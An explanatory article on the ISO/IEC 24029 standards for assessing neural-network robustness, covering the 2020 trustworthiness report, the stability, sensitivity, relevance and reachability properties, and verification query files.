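# Standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks: the ISO/IEC 24029 series

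## What are the robustness standards, and what do they mean by robustness?

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether a network continues to perform as well as before when the conditions around it change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series jointly, and their shared subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepares the text. The three parts share the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, *Overview* (2021), surveys the methods in use. Part 2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), covers mathematical proof, and Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (draft, 2025), covers testing with data. A more general report on trustworthiness in AI,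 ISO/IEC TR 24028, preceded the series in 2020. According to Numalis, a French company that makes software for checking neural networks, its chief executive edits the whole series.

### How a small change of input can change the answer

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. It consists of simple processing elements that pass values to one another over weighted links, and each element applies a non-linear function to the values it receives. Training adjusts the weights. The non-linearity makes networks useful, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict on untested inputs.

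SC 42 uses an image classifier as its example in Part 2. The classifier takes the pixel intensities of a picture, computes a probability for each class on a fixed list (car, airplane and so on) and returns the most probable label. Suppose the input is a colour picture of a car, 100 pixels by 100. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the network receives 30,000 numbers. Suppose also that it answers "car", with the score for car 2 points ahead of the score for airplane, and that changing any single value by one unit moves this lead by only 0.0001 points. Random noise of one unit on every value typically moves the lead by only about 0.02 points, because most of the effects cancel. But someone who knows the network can change each value by one unit in the direction that reduces the lead. The 30,000 effects then add up to 3 points, and the label becomes "airplane", although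 a person would see no difference between the two pictures. These figures are invented and real networks are less regular, but small effects do add up in this way over many inputs.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Part 1 treats such errors as inherent in deep networks rather than as ordinary bugs, and warns that the known countermeasures are only partly effective.

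The change itself is a perturbation, whatever its origin. The largest amount by which each input value may change is the perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original picture and x′ an altered one, a radius of ε admits every x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i.

In the example, ε is 1. The network is robust for this picture at this radius if it returns "car" for every admitted x′, so one exception shows that it is not robust.

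Many perturbations occur without an attacker. ISO/IEC give the example of a medical scanner that never produces the same image of a patient twice, because the patient moves, the light in the room changes or the processing software adds noise. A radius also doesn't suit every kind of change. A car turned by five degrees looks much the same to a person, but individual pixels can change from dark to light where an edge has moved across them, so an assessor would specify the rotation by its angle.

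An assessor also has to settle which inputs the network should handle. The set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the network's environment, is its domain. For a system that captures faces, the attributes in Part 2's example include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and the share of the face that is visible, typically more than 70%. For a system that reads text, one attribute could be maximum sentence length. A photograph of a face partly covered by a scarf may therefore be a hard case inside the domain or fall outside it, depending on how the developer defined the domain.

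### A technical report, a standard and a draft

| Part | Subject | Kind of document | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical report | March 2021 | 31 pages |
| 2 | Formal methods | International standard | August 2023 | 23 pages |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft international standard | December 2025 | 16 pages |

A technical report only informs, while an international standard can contain requirements that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. ISO approves an international standard only if at least 75% of the national member bodies that vote are in favour. According to the foreword to an older ISO document, *Guidelines for the selection of statistical methods in standardization and specification*, a simple majority is enough when a committee has gathered material of a different kind, such as an account of the state of the art. Part 1 is such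 an account. A supplier who advertises "compliance with ISO/IEC 24029-1" is making an empty claim, because Part 1 contains no requirements.

In the standards proper, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, under the two bodies' drafting rules (the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2). The December 2025 draft of Part 3 uses all three. At the start of a project, the organisation shall specify and document its robustness objectives and the metrics for them. It should work from the intended domain downwards to find the perturbations that the network will face. Later it may divide a varied set of test data into regions, but it shall justify the division, so that the choice does not skew the result. ISO standards are voluntary, so even a "shall" binds only those who claim conformity or whom a law or contract obliges to conform.

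On the dated evidence, Part 3 is not yet a standard. An ISO/IEC project record dates its start to 22 August 2023, the month Part 2 came out. According to the Serbian standards institute, which reproduces ISO's stage codes, the ISO/IEC draft was registered on 2 December 2025 and the ISO/IEC enquiry ended on 28 April 2026. In between, national bodies consulted their own experts on the text; BSI, the British body, issued it for comment on 2 February. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's page for the draft and ISO's list of SC 42 projects both still gave the stage as 40.60, close of voting, which means that the ballot has ended but does not indicate the result. A page at StandICT.eu, a European standardisation project, still described Part 3 as a draft in early September, but the page is undated and may be out of date.

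A second vote normally follows, on a final draft and with the same 75% threshold (ISO, 2026). For Part 2, the vote on the draft closed on 4 October 2022, ISO/IEC registered the final draft in January 2023, and the standard was published in August, ten months after the vote. At that pace Part 3 would appear around February 2027, though one precedent is thin evidence for a date. A final draft could already exist, so anyone who relies on the December wording should first check ISO's page. The December draft's cover warns that the text can change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an international standard.

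Parts 1 and 2 have not been revised since they were first published. In mid-July, ISO/IEC's page for Part 1 still showed the 2021 edition as current. ISO's June list shows no revision project for either part, which is some evidence that none was under way, since the list does mark other documents for revision. These include ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, which both Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 draw on when they class robustness as a component of reliability.

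### What "under any circumstances" can mean

Part 1 defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the document mainly concerns changes in the input data, such as a change of domain, but the committee kept the definition broad to avoid excluding hardware failure and other problems.

Nobody can test a system under literally "any circumstances". The 100-by-100 picture is one of 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of its size, a number with more than 72,000 digits. Even small changes to one photograph produce too many variants to test. With a radius of one unit, each value can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, which gives up to 3³⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants, a number with more than 14,000 digits. "Any circumstances" also includes conditions other than pixel changes, such as a failing memory chip or a camera mounted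 upside down.

Every assessment therefore replaces the general ability with a list of named properties that someone can check. In the draft of Part 3, the committee repeats the definition and adds that several related properties underlie it, which it sorts by domain. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain. For a system that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, these could be a cheap microphone or a rare technical term borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside that domain, such as Austrian German, which the system was not designed for but may well encounter. Part 2 instead sorts by kind of behaviour, into four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. ISO/IEC state that this set is not exhaustive. A finding of robustness always concerns particular properties, so a reader of a test report needs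 to know which ones were assessed.

"Maintain its level of performance" also needs care, because it sets no minimum. Suppose that one network recognises 60% of road signs in both clear weather and fog, while another recognises 95% in clear weather and 80% in fog. By the definition, the first is more robust, even though the second recognises more signs in both conditions. The draft of Part 3 says that robustness builds on an existing property of performance and describes how that performance changes in extreme or unwanted conditions. Measuring robustness therefore cannot replace measuring performance.

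Part 1 distinguishes robustness, which concerns maintaining performance, from stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and notes that a network can have one without the other. A network that answers "car" to every picture is perfectly stable, but its accuracy drops as soon as the share of cars in the traffic falls. Conversely, fog might turn fifty right answers into wrong ones and fifty wrong answers into right ones, changing the outputs without changing the accuracy. The committee still calls stability a strong indicator of robustness, reasoning that it makes the outcome more predictable. This matters for the rest of the series because formal methods are best suited to proving stability, and such a proof supports a claim of robustness in the defined sense only if one accepts the committee's reasoning.

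### Three families of methods

Part 1 groups assessment methods into three families. For each family, it gives the question its methods can be used to answer, first about the system as it is and then about the system after conditions change.

| Family | What the evaluator does | Question about the system | Question when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on chosen datasets | Does the measurement reach the target, for instance a maximum number of defective units? | How much does the measured performance move? |
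| Formal | Proves a mathematical property over a domain | Does the system always stay within its safety bounds? | Do the new conditions still fall within the domain of the proof? |
| Empirical | Experiments, observes and applies expert judgement | Is the behaviour satisfactory in the scenario under test? | Is it still satisfactory in other scenarios? |

Statistical and empirical methods both rest on observation, but the committee chose to separate them by reproducibility. Two laboratories that compute the accuracy of the same network on the same dataset should get the same figure, whereas two experts who watch the same field trial may disagree about what they saw. Part 1 classes field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking as empirical methods. The committee advises that evaluators usually need to use statistical and empirical methods together.

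The answers also differ in strength. For the picture of the car, a formal method might prove that no change within ε = 1 alters the label, but the result holds only for that picture. A statistical test on ten thousand foggy photographs covers far more of the inputs the network will encounter, but it doesn't establish how the network will label the next photograph. Part 1 warns that testing is unlikely to vary the inputs enough to give any guarantee, and that validation usually needs approximations because both the inputs and the networks have so many dimensions.

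According to the committee, no single family of methods measures robustness as a whole. Each gives partial indicators, and the assessment relies on all of them together. This is sensible, but the overview offers no rule for weighing the indicators against one another, for example when a network passes its field trial but fails a proof. Part 2 develops the formal family and Part 3 the statistical one. The June 2026 project list has no part for empirical methods, so readers have only the 2021 overview for those.

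### From goals to a decision

Part 1 describes a six-step workflow that applies to every method. A motorway camera whose network detects cars can serve as an example.

1. State the robustness goals. The assessor names what to test, the metrics and the criteria for the decision, and may submit them to stakeholders for approval. For the camera, a criterion could be that accuracy in fog lies no more than 3 percentage points below accuracy in clear weather.
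2. Plan the tests. This step settles the methods, the test environment, the collection of data, the ranges of values and the edge cases. Its product is a testing protocol, a document that gives the rationale, design, analysis and record-keeping. For its contents the committee points to the plan that medical researchers write before a clinical investigation.
3. Conduct the tests according to the protocol, on a real road, in simulation or both.
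4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from the first step.
5. Interpret the results. A loss of 5 points in fog might, on inspection, come entirely from pictures taken at night.
6. Decide whether the network has met the test objective. If it has not, the process goes back to whichever earlier step was deficient.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first step. The committee's example of an inadequate goal is that the network be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network could satisfy this completely or not at all, depending on which dissimilar inputs the tester picks. The improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain, that they can be hypothetical as well as physically realisable, and that the metrics come from a stated list. But elsewhere in Part 1 the committee defines a statistical robustness property by one or more thresholds that must hold on some test data,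 and the improved goal is incomplete by that definition because it includes no number. Without a figure such as the 3 points for the camera, the tester has no basis for the decision in the sixth step.

In the second step, the scale and diversity of the test data, its outliers, and its mix of real and synthetic examples can affect the result. Part 1 lists these factors but does not go into detail on how to handle them.

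The return loop after a failed test also leaves room for abuse, because the permitted repairs include changing the metrics. A team whose camera fails in fog could improve the network, or it could look for a metric on which it passes. Stakeholder approval and a written protocol make switching metrics harder to hide, but in a technical report both are only suggestions. The draft of Part 3 is stricter and requires the organisation to define thresholds when the project begins and justify them in its documentation. It makes an exception for a team that has not set a threshold by then, which must set one during design and development, taking into account a baseline measurement of performance. That team already knows roughly how well its network performs when it chooses the threshold.

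## What did the 2020 trustworthiness report say about robustness?

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), numbered TR 24028, is a 43-page technical report published in May 2020, ten months before Part 1 of the robustness series. SC 42 wrote both. The report surveys threats to AI systems, ways of mitigating them, and approaches to assessing qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy. It leaves levels of trustworthiness out of scope, so readers can't use it to grade a system or find out how robust a system must be. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

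The committee defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A patient, a hospital and the maker of a diagnostic system may all expect different things from it, so the committee advises specifying who trusts whom, and in what respect. This is why the report, after reviewing existing frameworks such as risk management, covers the stakeholders and what they value before turning to the vulnerabilities of AI systems and then the mitigations, which include testing.

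The committee discusses robustness under mitigations. It is neither one of the report's 49 defined terms nor one of the twelve characteristics that the committee lists as examples of trustworthiness. The committee explains it only in the running text, in several slightly different wordings.

### Adversarial attacks as a security threat

The committee names three security threats specific to machine learning, in addition to ordinary ones such as software bugs and data breaches. In data poisoning, attackers tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing. In an adversarial attack, they slightly alter the network's input, for example a traffic sign in front of a driverless car. In model stealing, they send the network many queries and train a copy on the answers. A separate subclause covers attacks on hardware and memory.

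The 2020 report covers adversarial examples under security rather than under robustness. Its passages on robustness mention external interference, harsh environments and unfamiliar inputs, but not deliberate attacks, and its clause on mitigation has no subclause on defending against such attacks. Part 1 of the robustness series, published the following year, covers adversarial examples and robustness together.

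According to the text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, attackers and defenders are in an arms race, and stronger attacks often make a new defence useless within weeks. The committee adds, as reassurance, that these attacks are hard to generalise and need close knowledge of a network's internal structure, which production systems usually hide. The report's account of model stealing weakens the point about hidden structure. An attacker who has trained a copy of a network knows everything about the copy and can design altered inputs on it before trying them on the original, so secrecy makes an attack harder but doesn't show that the network is robust.

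### Robustness above reliability, or below it

The committee defines reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specific period, and resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. Robustness, which it defines in almost the same words as Part 1, "encompasses resilience, reliability and potentially more attributes". Its example is a network that handles inputs it has never seen because it has not overfitted, meaning it has not learned the quirks of its training data along with the pattern.

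The committee also paraphrases reliability as giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Most networks with fixed weights do this, and a network can do it even if its outputs are always wrong. An adversarial example does not violate reliability in this sense, because the altered picture is a different input. Robustness is a stricter requirement because it also covers inputs that change.

ISO/IEC 25059 reverses the order by making robustness one component of reliability, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series follows this model. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a fixed list of characteristics and sub-characteristics that suppliers and buyers can both use to describe a system. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024) is the European edition of the 2023 text.

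In the 2020 report, robustness implies reliability, because a system that performs under any circumstances also performs under the stated ones. The quality model lists robustness under reliability, but that placement implies nothing about how strong a property robustness is. The general software model defines reliability as performance under specified conditions, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary from a project on documenting software architecture. The placement is therefore still awkward, because robustness concerns any circumstances and so is broader than the category it is listed under.

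Readers of a quality report may take "robust" to mean more than the tests showed. Suppose a supplier has tested a motorway camera in fog and calls it robust. A reader who knows the 2020 report could conclude that the camera also recovers quickly from a power cut, which nobody tested. A reader who knows the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 would look for that result under a separate heading. Four invented findings about the camera would fit into the draft second edition of that standard, circulated by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), as follows.

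| Finding | Characteristic | Sub-characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises 95% of cars in clear weather | Functional suitability | Functional correctness |
| In fog, the figure falls to 92% | Reliability | Robustness |
| It works again ten seconds after a power cut | Reliability | Recoverability |
| In dense traffic, each answer takes twice as long | Performance efficiency | Time behaviour |

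The last row also shows that the draft defines robustness as maintaining the level of functional correctness, while the 2020 report defines it as maintaining the level of performance. Slower answers in dense traffic could therefore count against robustness under the 2020 definition, but not under the draft's.

An adversarial test is harder to classify because it could go under robustness or under resistance, a sub-characteristic of security. It makes sense to report it under one heading and refer to it from the other.

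The quality model is better for the headings because it is an international standard and the robustness series uses it. The report should name the edition and state which conditions the assessor tested. It should not call the system reliable on the basis of a good robustness result alone, because the draft also includes faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability under reliability.

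ISO/IEC (2023) marked the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 for revision on 31 October, four months after publishing it. Voting on the draft ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, and in June the status page for ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* listed the vote as closed but gave no result. arc42 refers to a final draft, which would mean the text has passed that stage, but arc42 is a secondary source. CEN gives a publication date of 18 July 2027. The list of main changes does not include robustness, so the reversal will probably remain in the revised edition. Some other headings will change because the draft follows a newer edition of the general software model; for instance, "usability" becomes "interaction capability".

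### What robustness means for different tasks

Later in the 2020 report, the committee breaks robustness down by what the system does.

- For interpolation, where the network estimates a number such as the distance to the next car, the response should stay within acceptable limits on any valid input.
- For classification, the labels should be consistent on known inputs and on inputs within a certain range of them.
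- For solving a problem, such as planning a route, the solution should still work after an acceptable change to the problem, for example a closed street.
- For scoring, the scores should not differ radically between known inputs and similar unknown ones.

Three of the four descriptions are much narrower than "any circumstances", because they cover only inputs or problems that are not too different from familiar ones. The committee doesn't specify how different is too different. The perturbation radius in the later series sets this limit for small numerical changes.

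The report also contains an early sketch of how to prove such properties. Under formal methods, the committee lists two measures, with one sentence on each. One of them, "uncertainty", concerns how much the network's response varies, and is used to check that generalisation has not introduced unstable behaviour. The name is confusing because "uncertainty" in machine learning more often refers to how unsure a prediction is. The committee's measure is closer to what Part 2 calls sensitivity.

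"Maximum stable space" concerns how far inputs can differ from the training data without changing the classification. For a single picture, it is roughly the largest set of altered versions that all keep the label. In the earlier car example, changes within a radius of one unit could reduce the label's lead by 3 points, and the lead was 2 points. If pixel values could change by fractions, the label would therefore hold for any radius below two-thirds of a unit. Real networks are less regular, and finding the space for them takes the formal methods that Part 2 describes.

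Both terms reappear in Part 1's clause on formal methods. The 2020 report gives their names and the intuition behind them, but no formula or procedure. It describes the stable space in terms of the AI system's own ability to prove stability, although an analyst produces the proof with a separate tool.

### Testing without a known right answer

In software testing, an oracle is a source of the correct output for a given input. For a program that adds sales tax, a pocket calculator can serve as the oracle. For a network that gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, one patient's outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, because the patient either survives or does not. This is the oracle problem, which the committee describes as the difficulty of establishing whether an individual test has met its success criteria.

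The committee links the problem to non-deterministic software, which can behave differently from one run to the next. That is only part of the cause, because a network with fixed weights may return exactly 70% every time and the tester still doesn't know whether the figure is right.

The report offers several ways around the problem. One is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs instead of checking one output against the truth. The mirror image of a car is still a car, so if a network labels the two images differently, at least one label is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. Passing the test proves less, since a network that labels both images "airplane" also passes. The relation also has to be valid for the images being tested, since a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right".

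Many robustness tests check that the label stays the same after a change too small to matter, whatever the right label is. A tester can therefore check stability on unlabelled photographs, but needs labels to measure accuracy. The draft of Part 3 includes metamorphic tests.

Other methods rely on people to supply the missing answer. A panel of experts can review the output of a system that replaces expert judgement, although the committee warns that experts may disagree. In a benchmark, people have usually decided the right answers in advance, but only for the inputs in that dataset. For activities that normally need a licence, such as driving or medical treatment, the committee suggests testing the system on representative data against a threshold based on human performance. This shows whether the system as a whole meets the threshold, but not whether any particular answer was right.

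The committee also recommends simulation for systems that could meet an almost infinite number of situations, and climatic chambers and vibration tests for robots. It argues that field trials can be the better way to assess the quality of AI systems, because these are meant to generalise rather than reproduce specified behaviour exactly, as traditional software should. But it concedes that field trials vary greatly in method, number of users and documentation. The strictest model is in medicine, where an AI system may have to go through a clinical investigation under ISO 14155. Part 1 of the robustness series took field trials, benchmarking and the clinical model from this report.

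In the 2020 report, the committee accepts that it may be unnecessary or impossible to resolve a failed functional test, because a system with variable results can still be useful. This is reasonable for a film recommender, but it needs more caution for a braking system, where it would let a supplier excuse almost any failure. The threshold rules in the draft of Part 3 make this harder.

### What later documents have replaced

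In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the first edition of the report as published, with no sign of a revision or withdrawal. The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25059 cites the report for the view that trustworthiness is a set of requirements on a system.

Many of the 2020 report's topics now have their own documents. The robustness series covers how to assess robustness in far more detail. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) describes testing techniques across an AI system's life cycle, which partly meets the committee's 2020 call for new verification standards. An undated progress report from SC 42 lists further projects on explainability, transparency, bias, control and functional safety. These documents are a better starting point for planning an assessment, because the 2020 report contains no procedure to follow.

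Work on the question of levels has also begun at IEEE, the engineers' association. In April 2026 a working group there approved a first draft of a standard with scoring mechanisms for trustworthiness, including robustness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness*, a project registered in February 2024, could overlap more directly with the 2020 report. It is to give an overview of the concept for information technology in general. Its published scope does not mention replacing TR 24028.

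The report is still useful because it makes connections that a specialised standard can easily leave out. For example, the committee identifies a prediction's dependence on mostly one input variable as a risk to robustness. An error in that variable can spoil the result even if the other data are good. Part 2's relevance property, which orders inputs by their effect, can help detect such dependence.

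The committee also warns that people place more trust in more robust and accurate systems, and may then rely on them in situations the systems were not built to handle. It cites aviation as a field where very reliable systems have led to over-reliance. Testing the network alone would not reveal this problem, because the failure depends on what the operator does.

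## How is a robustness property written down so that it can be proved?

A proof needs a statement that is either true or false. "The camera copes with bad weather" is too vague to prove because it doesn't define "bad weather" or "copes". Clause 5 of Part 2 explains how to describe the domain over which a property should hold, and sets out four kinds of property to check over that domain. The clause is in prose, so the formulas below come from the research literature or use its notation.

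Researchers usually write a property as a pair of conditions, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). An input condition Φ selects the inputs, and an output condition Ψ describes the acceptable answers. The network N has the property if

Φ(x) implies Ψ(N(x)), for every input x.

An input that satisfies Φ but violates Ψ is a counterexample.

### Bounding the domain

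ISO/IEC require that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. They also recommend that the description be sufficient for the system's task, that the training data represent the data expected in use, and that the attributes have limits.

An attribute with limits gives the assessor a way to generate new inputs from an existing one. In ISO/IEC's own example, the attribute is the angle of a picture that the network correctly classifies as a car, and the limits are 5 degrees in either direction:

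label(rotate(x, θ)) = car, for every angle θ from −5° to 5°.

A tester who tries every whole degree checks eleven pictures. A proof also covers the angles in between, such as 3.7 degrees.

The table shows which tasks each of the four properties suits and what its criterion, the rule for judging the network, has to contain.

| Property | Suitable tasks | Contents of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Classification and other decisions | Shall define the domain, the output values and the expected property |
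| Sensitivity | Interpolation and regression, where the network estimates a number | Shall define the domain and the thresholds |
| Relevance | Tasks that a person could also do | Should present the domain and the expected result, or else the method for evaluating the result |
| Reachability | Control of a system that acts repeatedly on its environment | Covers a set of initial states, which the criterion can specify |

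### Stability and sensitivity

For a classifier, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) expresses stability around an input x as

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x), for every x′.

Here f(x) is the list of scores, argmax picks the label with the highest score, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, which can be measured in several ways. The earlier car example limits the change to each colour value separately, whereas *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) limits the sum of all the changes. For a picture with 30,000 values, a radius of 1 allows a total change of 30,000 units under the first rule and one unit under the second. A report that gives a radius must therefore also give the distance measure.

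The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the correct label. A network that labels a picture of a lorry "car" and gives every slightly altered version the same label satisfies the formula, even though it is wrong every time. Part 1's warning that a stable network need not be robust therefore applies to proofs as well. Replacing argmax f(x) with the correct label solves this problem, as in the rotation example, and ISO/IEC note that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output.

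Stability is also the wrong goal where the correct output should change abruptly. ISO/IEC advise against using it to assess a chaotic system, but allow it for comparing networks on such a system.

Sensitivity replaces "the same label" with a limit δ on how far the output may move. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the formula as

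‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for every x′.

A proven limit on how much a network's output varies can be turned into a limit on its error. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the next car with an error of 0.5 metres on one picture, and a proof shows that small changes to the picture move the estimate by at most 1 metre. If the true distance stays the same, the error on any of the altered pictures is at most 1.5 metres.

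A stricter version, Lipschitz robustness, ties the change in output to the size of the change in input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

Halving the change in the picture then also halves the permitted change in the estimate.

Researchers use the word "robustness" for both stability and sensitivity. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define local robustness as an unchanged output, while Cordeiro and colleagues allow the output to change by up to δ. For a classifier, the second definition guarantees an unchanged label only if δ is small enough. In the earlier example, "car" is 2 points ahead of "airplane". If no score can move by more than δ, the lead shrinks by at most 2δ, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same if δ is below 1, but not if δ is 1.5.

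Part 2 defines sensitivity by how much the output varies, but according to the note below the definition, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of Part 2 describes sensitivity as responding to informative changes, so the note looks like a drafting error and the definition is the safer guide.

### Local and global properties

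A local property, such as the one about the rotated car, concerns variations of one sample input, which form its neighbourhood. ISO/IEC say that assessors verify local properties more often because they are easier to specify. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), network designers would ideally like to know about all the relevant neighbourhoods, and are not typically interested in just one. In practice, an assessor attempts the local proof for many samples and reports the share that pass.

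A global property covers every possible input. ISO/IEC's example is aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and engineers can state its valid range. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, comes from this area. As Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, the network takes five measurements of an intruding aircraft's position and movement relative to one's own, and returns one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right or clear of conflict. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" in any encounter where the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, whether or not that encounter has been recorded.

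In the research literature, "global robustness" often has a narrower meaning. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between two runs of the same network. In the notation used above, any two inputs in the domain that are within ε of each other must have outputs within δ of each other.

Such a requirement is usually too strict for a classifier's label. A series of pictures could turn a car into an airplane in steps smaller than ε. If no step may change the label, the first and last pictures must have the same label, so the network can't distinguish cars from airplanes. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version, confidence-based robustness, which allows exceptions for inputs close to the boundary between two labels.

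### Relevance and expert disagreement

A relevance property concerns how the inputs rank by their effect on an output. The assessor checks whether this ranking meets the developer's requirement, for example that the pixels on the wheels matter most when the network identifies a vehicle. The purpose is to find out whether the network gives the right answer for the right reasons. A network that recognises cars by the road beneath them may do well on test pictures but fail to recognise cars in a car park.

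Relevance differs from the other properties because experts can disagree about the same result. ISO/IEC acknowledge that two networks can have very different orderings which are both acceptable. They recommend that the protocol for comparing networks include a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote. A formal method may compute the ordering exactly, but a vote to accept it is a human judgement, so the final step is empirical under Part 1's classification. ISO/IEC suggest partly addressing this by turning experts' decisions into new requirements for automated tests.

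There is also no single formula for "impact". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stability query in which only a chosen set of inputs A may change:

x′ᵢ = x ᵢ outside A and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε inside A implies the same label, for every x′.

If A contains the pixels of the road and the query succeeds, changes to the road alone within this radius cannot alter the label. This separates inputs that can change the decision on their own from inputs that cannot, but it doesn't rank them. An assessor could rank the parts of the picture by finding the smallest radius at which changing each part alone alters the label.

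Some properties can be checked by a tool directly, without a vote. Bollig gives the example of a network that grants loans, where fairness requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. The required relevance of those features is therefore zero.

### Reachability

The properties so far concern single answers, but a controller gives many answers in succession, and each one changes the situation in which it gives the next. If sₜ is the state of the system at step t, the network chooses an action f(sₜ), and a model g of the environment determines the next state:

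sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ)).

A typical reachability property requires that a system starting from any permitted initial state does not enter a set of failure states within a given number of steps. ISO/IEC again use aircraft as the example, with collisions as the failure states. The property can also name goal states that the system must reach. If the environment involves chance, the property concerns the probability of reaching the failure or goal states.

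Suppose a neural network sets the step length of a robot that is 10 metres from a wall and should cover half the remaining distance in each step. A proof shows that the network's step length is never wrong by more than 1 metre. In the worst case, the robot moves 6 metres, then 3, which leaves it 1 metre from the wall. The next correct step is half a metre, but the robot may move 1.5 metres and hit the wall, even though every step was within the proven limit.

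For the same reason, proving ACAS Xu's Property 3 doesn't show that two aircraft will avoid each other, since the property covers only one advisory. Reachability is closer to what people mean by safety, but the result depends on the environment model, for instance on how quickly the pilots respond. Tool developers treat reachability as a separate problem, and the competition report by Sasaki et al. (2026) covers a category for this closed-loop behaviour.

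### Closed questions, open questions and comparisons

A stability property can be framed as a closed question, such as "is the variation under this threshold?", or an open one, such as "what is the largest stable domain?". A closed question has a yes-or-no answer, which suits a pass mark fixed in advance. The answer to an open question is a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough.

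An assessor can often answer an open question with a series of closed ones, because a label that holds at one radius also holds at every smaller one. In the earlier car example, with fractional changes allowed, the label holds for any radius below two-thirds of a unit. The assessor asks about 0.5 (yes), 1 (no), 0.75 (no) and 0.625 (yes), and learns that the limit lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Some tools also return "inconclusive", which leaves a wider range for the limit.

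*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) takes a similar approach to sensitivity, aiming to find the threshold at which each network passes. However, the verification tool's limits restricted the check for small neighbourhoods of inputs to fixed values around the training points.

ISO/IEC set three requirements for comparing networks by stability, sensitivity or relevance. The networks must perform the same task, and the criterion must apply to the same domain and prove the same objective. The same-domain requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose one supplier reports stability at a radius of 1 on colour values from 0 to 255, and another at a radius of 0.01 on values scaled to between 0 and 1. The second radius is larger, because it equals 2.55 units on the first scale. Clause 5 sets no conditions for comparing networks by reachability, although a fair comparison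 would need at least the same environment model and initial states.

Two networks can meet all three requirements and still differ in provable robustness by chance. Training starts from random values, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* finds that provable robustness varies greatly with these values. A buyer comparing two designs should therefore ask for results from several training runs of each, which clause 5 does not require.

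### Property files for verification tools

To check a property with a verification tool, practitioners usually prepare two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for machine learning models. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a query language designed for this purpose. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple query in version 1.0 of the language, and the query below follows its style. It is for a toy network with two inputs. The sample's input values are 0.50 and 0.20, and the radius is 0.01. Y0 is the score for "car" and Y1 is the score for "airplane".

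```
; each input may change by at most 0.01
(assert (and (<= 0.49 X0) (<= X0 0.51)))
(assert (and (<= 0.19 X1) (<= X1 0.21)))

; "airplane" scores at least as high as "car"
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The last line describes the failure because the tool searches for an input that satisfies every line. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the writer has to negate the desired property by hand. If the writer enters the desired behaviour instead, the tool will return a satisfying input even for a good network.

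ACAS Xu's Property 3 fits this format well, with five input ranges and one constraint on the advisory. Images need longer queries. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a query for small images that is about two thousand lines long, although the mathematics fits on one line. The 100-by-100 colour picture of a car would need 30,000 lines for the inputs alone.

Rotation cannot be expressed directly, because version 1.0 allows only linear limits on pixel values. An assessor can instead add the rotation to the network as an extra first stage, so that the angle becomes the input.

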